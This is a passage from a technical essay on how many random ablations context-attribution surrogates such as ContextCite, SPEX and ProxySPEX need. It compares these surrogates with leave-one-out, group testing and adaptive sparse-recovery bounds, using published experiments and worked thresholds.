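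On TyDi QA, 32 ablations were enough to match or beat the other methods. If the required number grew in proportion to d, a budget of 32 for CNN DailyMail would correspond to 164 for TyDi QA, and 32 should have done badly there. The k log d estimate fits the result much better because, for a fixed k, it rises by only half between the two datasets.

This support is indirect, however, because the other methods may also get worse on long articles, and the surrogate could beat them without being equally accurate at both lengths. The tasks also differ, and k may be smaller for TyDi QA's short factual answers than for summary sentences. If so, 32 ablations could be enough for TyDi QA even if the number needed depended more strongly on d than k log d implies.

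The contexts were also short by current standards. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only examples that fit in Llama-3-8B's 8,192-token window with 512 tokens left for the response. If the 872-sentence article passed this filter, its "sentences" average fewer than nine tokens. Many are presumably headings or list entries, which are unlikely to affect an answer. A book with 872 full sentences could be a harder case.

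### Later experiments

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* again fits surrogates with 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations. It uses two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and 400 validation examples from each of CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. It also attributes DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B's final answers to parts of the reasoning that the model writes before answering. It reports the top-5 drop and LDS, with both sentences and single tokens as sources.

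The surrogates are the standard of comparison for AT2, a method that needs less computation and learns how much weight to give each attention head. AT2 performed about as well as surrogates that used "a substantial number of ablations". Another passage in the paper gives 32 passes as the minimum for ablation methods to perform similarly. These results extend the earlier ones to more models and to reasoning text, but they are not an independent replication, because the two papers share their first and last authors and the surrogate keeps the same settings.

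One of its experiments compares AT2 with a 32-ablation surrogate for pruning context. On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, it removed the passages that each method scored lowest and had the model answer again. Pruning with AT2 improved answers more than pruning with the surrogate.

A shortage of ablations is probably not the main reason. The sources were whole passages, and each question comes with only a small number of them, so the surrogate most likely had more ablations than sources. The questions also require combining facts from two passages, which causes errors in the surrogate's fit that more ablations cannot remove. AT2 also had the advantage of training on 2,000 other HotpotQA examples.

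#### Sixty-four ablations on conversations

*Tokengeist* used ContextCite, with 64 ablations per attribution, to find which earlier turns of a conversation led to a claim by an AI agent. The conversations came from ConFETTI and TauBench, two benchmarks of agents that call software tools. The table shows how often each method found the original source of a claim, such as a user's message, when applied once to the whole conversation. The percentages are averages over four open-weight models.

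| Method | Sources found, ConFETTI | Sources found, TauBench |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 33.7% | 15.4% |
| AT2 | 39.1% | 19.9% |
| ContextCite, 64 ablations | 39.1% | 24.0% |
| AttnTrace, 30 passes on random parts of the context | 46.8% | 28.1% |
| Embedding similarity | 58.5% | 39.8% |

ContextCite does much worse than embedding similarity, which needs no pass through the attributed model. *Tokengeist* suggests that this happens on ConFETTI because 64 ablations provide too little data for contexts with a median of 77 sentences.

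There are reasons to doubt this explanation. 64 ablations are enough to recover about seven relevant sentences out of 77, according to the noise-free threshold. Average attention and AT2 also found no more of the sources than the surrogate did, even though they fit no regression to the conversation.

*Tokengeist* gives what may be a better explanation, which applies to such methods in general. An agent often looks something up, restates it, and later relies on its restatement. Removing the original message then has little effect on the final claim, so an accurate surrogate should give that message a low weight. When *Tokengeist* applied ContextCite repeatedly, tracing each restatement back to its sources, it found 83% to 85% of the original sources on ConFETTI with the same 64 ablations per step. Each step back also searches a shorter context, so this comparison does not entirely rule out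 a shortage of ablations.

ContextCite had the lowest score of the five methods for locating the right words within a turn, at 8.6% on ConFETTI against 10.6% to 13.8% for the others. Too few ablations could be the cause, because the fit may then pick the wrong sentence in the right turn. The score could also be low because the benchmark's correct answers come from language models that traced where information originated, while the surrogate measures what changed the response. Running the same test at 128 and 256 ablations would help distinguish between these explanations.

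Few people would do that routinely because it takes too long. On Qwen2.5-7B, 64 ablations took an average of 9.5 seconds per claim on ConFETTI and 25.5 seconds on TauBench, while average attention took about 0.2 seconds on ConFETTI. Tracing a claim back through a TauBench conversation took 70 seconds on average and 817 seconds in the worst case.

#### Equal budgets

Comparisons between methods are easier to interpret when each method can make the same number of model calls. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) compares ContextCite, SHAP, random selection and its own method, which chooses new ablations based on earlier results, in this way. Besides the top-k drop, it reports how similar in meaning the model's original response is to a new one written without the top sources. Such a test can show which method makes the best use of a fixed number of calls, but not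 whether that number is enough for accurate weights. Liaw and colleagues note that surrogates have no formal guarantee of accuracy for modern models and can fail when parts of the context interact.

### Would another set of masks give the same answer?

Dataset averages do not show how much one attribution depends on the particular masks drawn. By a rough calculation, each weight would have a typical error of about 2σ/√n even if the sources that matter were known before fitting. That is 0.35σ with 32 ablations and 0.125σ with 256, so two independent fits would typically differ on the same weight by about 0.5σ and 0.18σ, respectively.

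This hardly matters for the main sources in the Antarctic example. If σ were 5, the weights of 58.1 and 33.9 would each change by a few logits between sets of 32 masks, and their order would stay the same. The third weight, 3.06, could easily be estimated as 1 or 5.

The King Crimson response is less stable because its four largest weights are close together (1.82, 1.79, 1.71 and 1.46). The table gives the chance that a new fit puts a pair of sources in the wrong order, assuming these are the true weights and σ is 1.

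| Ablations | First and second reversed | First and fourth reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 48% | 24% |
| 64 | 47% | 15% |
| 128 | 45% | 7% |
| 256 | 43% | 2% |

With 32 ablations, the top-ranked sentence would be a nearly random choice among the leading three. More ablations quickly show whether the first source matters more than the fourth, but even 256 do little to show whether it matters more than the second. Real fits are probably less stable than this, because fitting also involves finding the relevant sources.

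Such reversals barely affect the usual scores. If two sentences have nearly equal effects, removing either one gives nearly the same top-1 drop, and swapping their weights barely changes the LDS. Surrogates fitted to 32 random ablations can therefore score well on average and still give two users different top citations for the same response. This is harmless if the user only wants to find an influential sentence, but it matters if the user reports one as *the* sentence that led to an answer.

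Running the same software twice may not reveal unstable scores. *Tokengeist* generates its masks from fixed random seeds, so a repeated attribution gives identical scores. This helps with reproducibility, but a user who wants to measure stability has to draw new masks. It takes less compute to split 64 existing ablations into two halves, fit each separately and compare the top sources. Each half is noisier than the full fit, so sources that lead in both are fairly reliable.

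Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding out a few ablations and computing the LDS on them, but this check is also imprecise for a single response. By a standard approximation, an LDS of 0.8 on eight held-out masks has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.96. With 32 held-out masks the interval narrows to roughly 0.6 to 0.9, but the check then takes as much computation as the original attribution. A very low score on eight masks is still a useful warning.

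### The experiments side by side

"Varied" marks experiments that compared several numbers of ablations, and "fixed" marks those that adopted one.

| Study | Models | Sources | Ablations | Measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Antarctic example | Llama-3-8B | 98 sentences | 32, fixed | Predicted against actual logits | Two strong sources with nearly additive effects |
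| Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Lasso against least squares | Llama-3-8B | Sentences, averages 32.4 and 103.3 | Varied | Error on held-out masks | Lasso accurate with fewer ablations |
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues, main comparison and appendix | Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B | Sentences, averages 32.4 to 165.8 | 32 to 256, varied | Top-k drop, LDS | 32 matched or beat other methods; more ablations improved scores |
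| Cohen-Wang and colleagues, larger model | Llama-3-70B | Sentences, averages 32.4 and 42.0 | 32, fixed | Top-k drop, LDS | Beat other methods |
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues, verification and pruning | Llama-3-8B | Sentences, averages 42.0 and 103.3 | 256, fixed | Detection of wrong answers, F1 | Top sources worked better than the whole context |
| *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, main comparison | Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | Sentences and tokens | 32 to 256, varied | Top-5 drop, LDS | AT2 comparable to surrogates with many ablations |
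| *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, pruning | Several models | HotpotQA passages | 32, fixed | F1 | Surrogate helped less than AT2 |
| *Tokengeist* | Four open-weight models | Sentences, median 77 on ConFETTI | 64, fixed | Original sources found | 39.1% on ConFETTI in one step, 83% to 85% when applied repeatedly |

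## How the count grows with more sources, finer sources and interactions

The contexts in these experiments averaged between 32 and 166 sentences. A user can increase the number of sources, d, by adding documents that don't affect the response, adding documents that do, or cutting the same text into smaller pieces. These changes have very different effects on n, the number of ablations needed.

Take a 98-sentence article in which three sentences matter. The table applies the noise-free threshold, 2k ln(d − k), after each change.

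| Context | Sources (d) | Relevant (k) | Threshold | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The article alone | 98 | 3 | 27 | 98 |
| With four unrelated articles | 490 | 3 | 37 | 490 |
| With four articles that each add three relevant sentences | 490 | 15 | 185 | 490 |
| The article in words, 20 per sentence, with five relevant in each relevant sentence | 1,960 | 15 | 227 | 1,960 |

Unrelated articles cost the least. They multiply the number of sources by five but raise the threshold by only ten ablations.

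This assumes that the new sentences have no effect. Suppose instead that every irrelevant sentence has a weight of 0.1 and the three relevant ones have weights of 2. The small weights are too weak to detect, so they act like misfit, and their combined variance grows in proportion to their number. The threshold then rises from 29 to 52 ablations, instead of from 27 to 37. With enough irrelevant sentences, the required number of ablations grows at least as fast as d.

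Adding relevant articles raises the threshold much more, by a factor of 6.8, which is the product of a factor of 5 from k and about 1.4 from the logarithm. A user can often avoid most of this increase by attributing one sentence of the response at a time. If the response has five sentences and each draws on three sentences from a different article, every fit has k = 3 and a threshold of 37. The same ablations can be used for all five fits, so the total stays close to 37 instead of rising to 185.

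### Words instead of sentences

Splitting sentences into words raises both d and k and weakens each source. If five words contribute equally to a sentence's weight of 2, each word has a weight of 0.4. With σ = 1, the threshold including misfit is 36 ablations for the three sentences and about 606 for the fifteen words.

That calculation assumes that words contribute separately, which is often false. Suppose a fact raises the logit by A only if all five of its words survive. On average, one in 32 half masks keeps all five, so 32 ablations have a 36% chance of never showing the effect. Finding one of the five words among 1,960 takes about 394 ablations under the earlier detection rule, compared with about nine if the whole sentence were a single source.

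Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried words as sources on DROP, a benchmark whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph. They attributed Llama-3-8B's responses to 1,000 random validation examples, using the same set-up as in their main comparison. ContextCite matched or beat the other methods, but its LDS was lower than it had been for sentences. They suggest this is because a statement may depend on many individual words, which makes the weights less sparse, and because words depend on one another more than sentences do, which makes a linear surrogate less accurate. They also say that words may need more ablations.

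The test doesn't separate these explanations, which matters because more ablations would fix a shortage of data relative to k but not misfit. The dataset also changed along with the size of the sources, so the arithmetic in DROP could be responsible. Testing DROP with sentences as sources would help isolate the effect of splitting.

The two published examples suggest that word weights can still be fairly concentrated. In one, about field goals in an American football game, the three largest weights are 7.28, 6.42 and 2.71. In the other, about a scoreless quarter, they are 14.1, 7.09 and 1.54. These are too few examples to rule out a loss of sparsity in general.

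Better evidence comes from fits with so many ablations that a shortage is implausible. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) fitted linear surrogates to the answers of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, using tens of thousands of masks per example. They measured R², the share of the variance in the model's output that the surrogate explains under new random masks. The best linear surrogate had an R² of 0.30 for DROP paragraphs of 64 to 127 words and 0.53 for HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 127 sentences.

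Both fits had more than 200 ablations per source, so most of the unexplained variance must be misfit. Dependence between words is therefore a likely cause of the low LDS on DROP. Lower sparsity could also contribute, and the comparison again varies source size and dataset together.

An R² of 0.53 for sentences is also surprisingly low, given that Cohen-Wang and colleagues found linear surrogates broadly faithful. The set-up may explain part of the gap. Kang and colleagues replaced sources with a placeholder instead of deleting them, asked for the shortest possible answers, and predicted the average log-probability per token instead of the logit. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so it probably responds less linearly to masks than the logit does.

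R² gives a convenient way to include misfit in the threshold. If the k relevant sources have equal weights, the earlier formula with σ simplifies to

$$n\;>\;\frac{2k\ln(d-k)}{R^2},$$

where R² is that of the best linear surrogate. For three relevant sources out of 98, an R² of 0.53 raises the threshold from 27 to 52 ablations, and an R² of 0.30 raises it to 91, almost as many as leave-one-out.

### Tens of thousands of sources

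Surrogates for training data provide a check at much larger d. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) fitted a Lasso to predict how an image classifier would respond to a given picture, based on which training images it had seen. Each ablation required training a new network on a random half of the data.

| Dataset | Training images (d) | Networks trained on half the data (n) | n/d |
|---|---|---|---|
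| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 300,000 | 6.0 |
| Functional Map of the World | 21,404 | 150,000 | 7.0 |

The predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the expected outputs on new random subsets. But ordinary least squares would also have had enough data, so this result is not evidence that the required number of ablations grows slowly with d.

In the poisoning tests described earlier, Lin and colleagues used the same dataset and found 65% to 87% of the poisoned images with only 15,000 to 18,700 submodels. They probably used fewer submodels largely because they were looking for a few strong causes, whereas Ilyas and colleagues wanted accurate predictions, which also depend on many weak causes.

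The number of relevant images also seems to be larger in the prediction task. Ilyas and colleagues could make the classifier mislabel about half of the CIFAR-10 test images by removing fewer than 200 training images, chosen separately for each test image. With k = 200, the noise-free threshold is about 4,300 networks, so 300,000 is probably far more than the Lasso needed to find the main causes.

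Training this many networks was practical because every network was reused for all 60,000 training and test pictures, each with its own Lasso fit. Spread across those fits, the training averaged five networks per fit. A user attributing a three-sentence response can spread the computation over only three fits.

The same regression can attribute behaviour to parts of the model itself. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) switched off random sets of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and recorded its accuracy on 120 history questions. Each test covered the 96 heads in a group of three layers and used 5,000 ablations, or 52 per head. Each ablation took about 1.7 seconds, so a test took roughly two and a half hours. The experiment follows work by Shah, Ilyas and Madry (2024) on attributing predictions to a network's internal components.

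Neither study tested for the smallest sufficient n, so the poisoning tests remain the best evidence that sparse regression can work with fewer ablations than sources when d is in the thousands.

### Adding interactions to the surrogate

To reduce misfit, the surrogate needs terms for combinations of sources. With mask entries of +1 and −1, the term for a pair or triple is the product of its sources' entries.

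In the earlier example of a response that needs two facts together, the logit relative to the baseline is exactly

$$1+x_1+x_2+x_1x_2 .$$

The last term is the linear surrogate's misfit. A surrogate with pairwise interactions can include it as a third relevant term. That surrogate then has no misfit and correctly predicts the effect of removing either sentence from the full context.

For 98 sources, the threshold is 27 ablations for the linear surrogate and 51 for the one with pairs. The interaction has the same effect on the threshold in both cases, because a misfit as large as one coefficient raises it by exactly as much as another relevant term. The increase comes entirely from the longer list of candidates, which adds 4,753 pairs to the 98 single sources and raises the logarithm of the total from 4.6 to 8.5.

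| Largest combination | Candidate terms, d = 98 | Natural logarithm | Ablations per relevant term, relative to single sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 source | 98 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 sources | 4,851 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 sources | 156,947 | 12.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 sources | 3.8 million | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| 5 sources | 71.7 million | 18.1 | 3.9 |

These figures are rougher than the earlier ones, because the product columns are uncorrelated with the others but not independent of them.

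Larger combinations also increase k. If a response needs three facts together, the exact formula has seven terms of equal size besides the constant: three single sources, three pairs and one triple. Five facts give 31 terms. The threshold is then about 167 ablations for three facts and 1,100 for five. A fact repeated in three or five sources produces the same number of terms, so an interaction surrogate needs just as many ablations to handle repetition.

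The main obstacle is computation, because a Lasso with a column for every combination of up to five sources would have 71.7 million columns for 98 sources and about 8 trillion for 1,000. Kang and colleagues could run methods that list every combination with at most 63 inputs for pairs, 31 for triples and 15 for groups of four.

### How SPEX avoids the search

SPEX, the method Kang and colleagues propose, chooses masks so that it can work out from the model's outputs which combinations matter, without listing the candidates. It assumes that only a few terms are large and that each of these involves few sources.

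1. Draw eight random patterns, each a subset of the sources. Combine them in all 256 possible ways, so that each combination flips the sources that appear in an odd number of the chosen patterns. This gives 256 masks. Run the model on each one.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to the 256 outputs. The result is 256 totals, and every possible term contributes to exactly one of them. If there are few large terms, many totals contain just one, and the total is then close to that term's coefficient.
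3. To find out which term it is, flip a further fixed set of sources in all 256 masks and run the model again. A term's contribution changes sign if the set contains an odd number of its sources. Repeating this with different sets gives the term a signature of sign changes, from which SPEX identifies the sources.
4. Subtract the terms already found. This can leave a single large term in totals that used to contain several, so SPEX repeats the identification until it finds no more.

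In a simplified version of the signature, the 98 sources are numbered in binary, which takes seven digits. Each digit has a set containing every source whose number has a 1 in that position. If a total contains one single-source term, flipping a set changes the total's sign only when the set contains that source. The seven results therefore give the source's number, without a search through all 98 candidates.

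Different pairs of sources could produce the same mixture of two numbers, and interference from small terms can reverse some signs. SPEX therefore chooses its sets of flips using a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code from digital communications. The code needs about t log₂ d sets, where t is the maximum number of sources in the term plus wrong signs in its signature.

Kang and colleagues set t to 5 and repeat the whole procedure with three independent groups of random patterns, because two terms that share a total in one group will probably have separate totals in another. With b patterns per group and C groups, the number of masks is therefore about

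$$C\,2^b\,t\log_2 d .$$

With C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, this gives about 23,000 masks for 64 sources and 38,000 for 1,000. SPEX actually uses somewhat more, because the code comes only in certain sizes and each group is also run without any flips. The count is 27,648 masks for 37 to 92 sources, 31,488 for 93 to 215, and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992.

Going from 64 sources to 1,000 therefore raises the number of masks by only 56%, but the number is very high to begin with. The 98-sentence Antarctic article would need 31,488 masks, nearly a thousand times the 32 that ContextCite used and more than 300 times the number needed for leave-one-out.

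Much of SPEX's ablation count comes from making its search fast. On HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 127 sentences, SPEX found 73 terms on average. By the threshold, a Lasso over all combinations of up to five sources would need about 2,600 ablations to find 73 terms among 98 sources, if a computer could handle one column per combination. That is a twelfth of what SPEX uses.

### What the extra masks buy

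Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with linear surrogates fitted to the same number of masks. They used 160 film reviews, 100 HotpotQA examples and 100 DROP examples, and tested each surrogate on 10,000 new random masks. For the reviews, the model was DistilBERT, a small classifier that judges whether a review is positive. The better linear surrogate in each row is either LIME or a ridge regression that weights all masks equally.

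| Sources | Number of sources | Masks (thousands) | R², best linear | R², SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA sentences | 16–31 | 22 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA sentences | 32–63 | 22–28 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA sentences | 64–127 | 28–31 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| DROP words | 64–127 | 28–31 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| DROP words | 256–511 | 35–39 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| DROP words | 512–1,023 | 39–43 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
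| Review words | 64–127 | 28–31 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Review words | 512–1,013 | 39–43 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Review words | 1,024–2,047 | 43 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

SPEX is better in every row, so interactions account for some of the misfit. The improvement tends to shrink as the number of sources rises, and it is only 0.10 for HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 127 sentences. Even with interactions, SPEX leaves more than a third of the variance in those contexts unexplained.

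For shorter contexts, a regression with a term for every pair can work as well as SPEX. On HotpotQA contexts of 32 to 63 sentences, ridge regression with all pairs had an R² of 0.59, slightly above SPEX's 0.57.

The average number of terms that SPEX found fell as the texts got longer, from 108 to 73 on HotpotQA and from 370 to 82 on the reviews. This probably reflects what SPEX can detect, so it is weak evidence for a constant k. With a fixed b, SPEX can separate only a limited number of terms, and it may lose more of the small ones to interference in a long text.

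SPEX can nonetheless identify useful combinations. One HotpotQA question with 128 sentences has 341,376 possible triples, and the strongest triple SPEX found was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. This is only one example, but SPEX also recovered more of the annotated sentences than the exhaustive methods did on contexts short enough to run both.

### Boosted trees and a tenth of the masks

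ProxySPEX reduces the number of masks by assuming that interactions are hierarchical. This means that if a combination of sources has a large term, smaller combinations of those sources usually do too. The example of two necessary facts has this structure, since x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ all have the same coefficient.

Butler and colleagues tested the assumption on 20 examples each from film reviews and image captioning. They took the largest terms in accurate SPEX surrogates, removed one source from each combination, and found that the smaller combination was also among the largest terms in more than 80% of cases. This supports the assumption for a classifier and an image–text model, but they did not test it on language models that answer questions from documents.

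The method starts with ordinary random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Each new tree fits the errors left by the previous ones. A tree splits the masks by whether they keep one source, then splits each group by another source. Because the second split happens within one branch of the first, the tree can capture an interaction without a list of pairs. An exact formula then converts the trees into the same kind of terms SPEX uses. About 200 terms were enough to keep nearly all the accuracy.

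This approach works badly when a combination of sources matters but the individual sources in it have no effect on their own. No single split then improves the fit, so the fit can't be used to pick the right source to split on first. Butler and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation whose only effects came from ten random combinations of five sources.

The main claim in ProxySPEX is that its method needs about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX for the same R², which the paper shows for the film reviews and image captioning. For the Antarctic article, a tenth of SPEX's number of ablations would be about 3,000. The method was only roughly three to five times faster, because fitting the trees also takes time.

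### Where a plain Lasso is still competitive

Butler and colleagues compared the Lasso, SPEX and ProxySPEX with budgets of α·d·log₂ d masks, for α of 2, 4, 6 and 8. They chose this formula because they assumed that the number of relevant terms, k, grows in proportion to d. That is more pessimistic than the assumption behind the 32 ablations in ContextCite, which keeps k fixed. For 98 sentences (d = 98), the budgets are about 1,300, 2,600, 3,900 and 5,200 masks.

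SPEX matched the Lasso only at the larger budgets. In a test at α = 8 of how much the output changed when the most influential sources were removed, SPEX beat the Lasso only on the film reviews. For 98 sentences, then, a linear surrogate is a better choice than SPEX up to several thousand ablations. By contrast, Kang and colleagues had reported that SPEX often beat linear surrogates even with a sixteenth of its usual masks.

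ProxySPEX's R² was higher than the Lasso's throughout this range, by about 15% to 25% on average, and its lead grew with the number of ablations. The Lasso's R² levelled off, so a user with thousands of ablations gains little by fitting a linear model to more of them. In the test with attention heads, ProxySPEX also chose better sets of heads to keep than the Lasso did, using the same 5,000 ablations.

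Few users attributing a response will have that many. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used at most 256 ablations, and the smallest budget in the comparison is five times that number and 40 times the 32 they also used. Neither paper compares accuracy in that lower range.

One could try interactions there without running the model again, because ProxySPEX and a Lasso with pairs both work on ordinary random masks. Kang and colleagues recommend fitting the Lasso directly when the sources are few enough and the combinations small enough to list every term. With 98 sources and 256 ablations, the threshold allows about 15 relevant terms among all single sources and pairs, which could be enough for a response that combines a few facts. The threshold allows only one relevant term with 32 ablations, and including pairs would probably make the attribution worse, because it would raise the number of ablations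 needed for three relevant sentences from 27 to 51 even if no pair mattered.

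## Other ways to spend the same model passes

Instead of using random masks, a user could remove sources one at a time, choose each mask based on earlier results, or train a method once and apply it to many responses. For short contexts, random masks are often not the best way to use a limited number of model passes.

### Removing each source once

Each leave-one-out pass measures one source's effect exactly, whereas random masking needs enough passes to distinguish that effect from the surrogate's misfit. With 98 sources and σ = 1, the detection rule requires about 3,700 random masks to find a weight of 0.1, while leave-one-out finds it in 98 passes.

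Setting n equal to d in the detection rule gives the weight at which the two methods need the same number of passes:

$$w=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{8\ln d}{d}} .$$

This threshold is 0.93σ for 32 sources, 0.61σ for 98 and 0.25σ for 872. Leave-one-out needs fewer passes to find sources weaker than this, so random masks are best for finding strong sources in long contexts.

This comparison assumes that sources contribute additively. When they don't, the best method depends on what the user wants to know. Whether an answer would have changed without a particular web page is best tested by removing that page from the full context, which takes one pass. Finding which sentences supplied a fact that several pages repeat requires masks that sometimes remove all the copies. But the weights from such masks describe the model's behaviour on half-empty contexts, which never occur in normal use.

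A user of leave-one-out can check for hidden copies with one more pass that removes all the low-scoring sources together. If the response becomes much less probable than their separate scores imply, those sources contain information that the single removals missed.

### Making single removals cheaper

*AttriBoT* combines several ways of reducing the computation that leave-one-out requires. One is to cache the language model's internal values for each token. These values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so after removing sentence 50, the model can reuse the cached values for the first 49. Caching halves the computation in theory, but in practice it made leave-one-out about 1.6 times faster. It changed the scores only through rounding.

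Caching saves almost no computation for random masks, because three in four remove at least one of the first two sentences. But each random mask leaves only about half of the context to process, so n masks take about as much computation as n/2 passes over the full context. Leave-one-out with caching takes as much as (d − 1)/2 full passes, so it is still fair to compare n with d.

Grouping sentences by paragraph saves more model passes. The user removes each paragraph in turn, joins the paragraphs with the largest effects into a shorter context, and then removes their sentences one at a time. This works if the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' effects, as it was in the HotpotQA test described earlier.

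The table gives the computation in passes over the full context, ignoring the question and response. The method in the third row keeps the best two groups and uses groups of about 4, 7 and 21 sentences, sizes that minimise the number of passes.

| Method | 32 sentences | 98 sentences | 872 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 31 | 97 | 871 |
| Leave-one-out with caching | 16 | 49 | 436 |
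| Groups, then sentences | 9 | 15 | 43 |
| 32 random half masks | 16 | 16 | 16 |

For the Antarctic article, grouping takes about as much computation as 32 random masks. For 872 sentences, random masks take less computation than grouping, even at the noise-free threshold of 41 masks for three relevant sources, or about 21 full passes. With two levels of grouping, the number of passes grows with the square root of d, whereas the threshold for random masks grows with the logarithm of d.

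A smaller "proxy" model of the same family can also reduce computation by estimating how probable the large model's response is under each removal. On HotpotQA, the leave-one-out scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model. A 1-billion-parameter model, which needs about a seventieth of the large model's computation, still reached 0.88. A more cautious approach uses the proxy only to shortlist sources, then scores the shortlist with the large model. The 8B model's top ten sources included 85% of the ones that stood out for the 70B model.

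The same substitution should work for random masks. But two models' effects can be highly correlated and still differ in size, and the largest weight in the King Crimson example differed greatly between the 8B and 70B models. Proxies are therefore safer for ranking sources than for measuring their effects.

Together, these techniques made attribution more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and 30 times faster than generating the response. This is plausible for HotpotQA, where using a 1B proxy saves up to a factor of 70, grouping saves a factor of about 4, and caching saves a factor of 1.6.

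*AttriBoT* also reports that its techniques matched ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less computation. It measured accuracy by how highly each method ranked the sources with unusually large leave-one-out scores. ContextCite estimates a different quantity, so it would fall short of a perfect score on this test even with unlimited ablations, much as leave-one-out does on LDS. The contexts also averaged only 38 to 50 sources, so random masks could save few passes.

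A more independent test used the sentences that HotpotQA's human annotators had marked as important. The 300-fold speedup reduced agreement with the annotators by only 10% compared with exact leave-one-out. Neither version can find duplicated facts, and *AttriBoT* strongly recommends removing duplicates from the context first.

### Searching by halves

Grouping is a simple adaptive method because the results for paragraphs determine which sentences to test. A more extreme version halves the candidates at every step.

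Suppose one sentence out of 128 led to the response. The user removes 64 sentences. If the response becomes less probable, the sentence is among those 64, and otherwise it is among the rest. The user then restores the full context, removes half of the remaining candidates, and continues with groups of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. This identifies the sentence in seven passes, compared with 128 for leave-one-out.

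But the noise-free threshold for random masks is only ten in this case. Seven masks chosen in advance would also be enough. The user numbers the sentences from 0 to 127 in binary and makes one mask for each of the seven digits, which removes every sentence with a 1 in that digit. The masks that make the response less probable show which digits are 1 in the number of the sentence it depends on. These masks can all run in parallel, while each halving step has to wait for the previous result.

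#### Copies and combinations

Now suppose two sentences state the decisive fact. At some step, the user removes a group containing only one of the copies. The response stays probable, so the user continues with the candidates left in place. From then on, the first copy is present in every test, so no removal has any effect and the search always ends at the last remaining candidate. If the copies are at random positions, the chance of ending at either one is 7/127, or 5.5%.

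The user can avoid this by keeping half of the candidates and removing everything else. The response then stays probable if the kept half contains at least one copy, so seven passes always find a copy. But this version fails when a response needs two facts together, because neither fact is enough once the search separates them. Removing groups from the full context works in that case and finds one of the two facts. The right search therefore depends on how the sources interact, which the user doesn't know in advance.

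Finding several relevant sources also takes more passes. If three sources out of 128 contribute additively, the user has to keep splitting every group that has an effect. Each split takes one pass to measure the effect of one half, and subtraction gives the effect of the other. There is one split at the first level, at most two at the second and at most three at each of the other five, so 18 passes are enough, plus one with the full context and one with all the sources removed. The noise-free threshold for random masks is 29.

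Group tests have two further weaknesses:

- **Opposite effects can cancel.** In a group with weights of 2 and −2, removing everything changes nothing, and the user discards both sources. Negative weights do occur, as with the heading "Ice shelves" in the Antarctic example.
- **Weak effects can add up.** If one sentence has a weight of 4 and the other 127 have weights of 0.1, a group of 64 weak sentences has a total effect of 6.4. The user then has to compare the two halves instead of looking for any fall.

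#### Adaptive methods for noisy results

Bandit algorithms are designed for noisy tests and run more tests on the candidates that look best so far. In one version, successive halving, the user tests every candidate a few times, drops the worse half, and tests each remaining candidate more times.

This helps little with the leave-one-out effect of a single source, because one pass gives the exact value. It is more useful for average effects over random masks, where each mask gives a noisy estimate. The bandit method in the equal-budget comparison described earlier chooses its ablations in a similar way.

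A simpler combination is to fit a Lasso to 32 random masks and then remove each of the ten highest-scoring sources on its own. For the Antarctic article, this takes 42 passes instead of 98 and gives exact single-removal effects for the sources most likely to matter. It can still miss a source that the Lasso ranked too low.

### What adaptive choice can gain in theory

The lower bound of order k log(d/k) from Do Ba and colleagues applies only to measurements chosen in advance. *On the Power of Adaptivity in Sparse Recovery* (Indyk, Price and Woodruff, 2011) showed that adaptive measurements can reduce the required number to order k log log(d/k). This result concerns the total squared error of the recovered weights.

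The improvement is large when d is huge but modest for documents. For 872 sources, log₂ d is 9.8 and log₂ log₂ d is 3.3, so the saving is roughly a factor of three, ignoring differences in the hidden constants. *Lower Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery* (Price and Woodruff, 2012) proves that the log log d term is unavoidable and that adaptivity can save no more than logarithmic factors when the error is the sum of absolute differences.

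The number of rounds matters too, because masks within a round can run in parallel. Price and Woodruff proved that a method with R rounds needs at least on the order of

$$R\,(\log d)^{1/R}$$

measurements. With base-2 logarithms and 872 sources, the expression is 9.8 for one round, 6.3 for two and 6.4 for three. If the constants were equal, the second round would bring all of the gain at this size. This is only a lower bound, however. Kamath and Price (2018), in *Adaptive Sparse Recovery with Limited Adaptivity*, note that earlier techniques gave no nontrivial bounds for fewer than five rounds.

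#### Noise and the limits of a mask

*On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (2011) proves that, with noisy measurements, adaptive methods are no better in the worst case than fixed ones, apart from a logarithmic factor. Spending half the budget finding the relevant sources and the other half measuring only those seems to reduce the mean squared error by a factor of about d/k, or 33 for three sources out of 98, but no adaptive method can achieve such a reduction for every sparse signal.

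*Constrained adaptive sensing* (2015) notes that the worst case consists of signals too weak to locate, and that adaptivity can still help a great deal when the relevant entries are easy to find. For context attribution, that would mean a few strong sources, but random masks already need few passes in that case.

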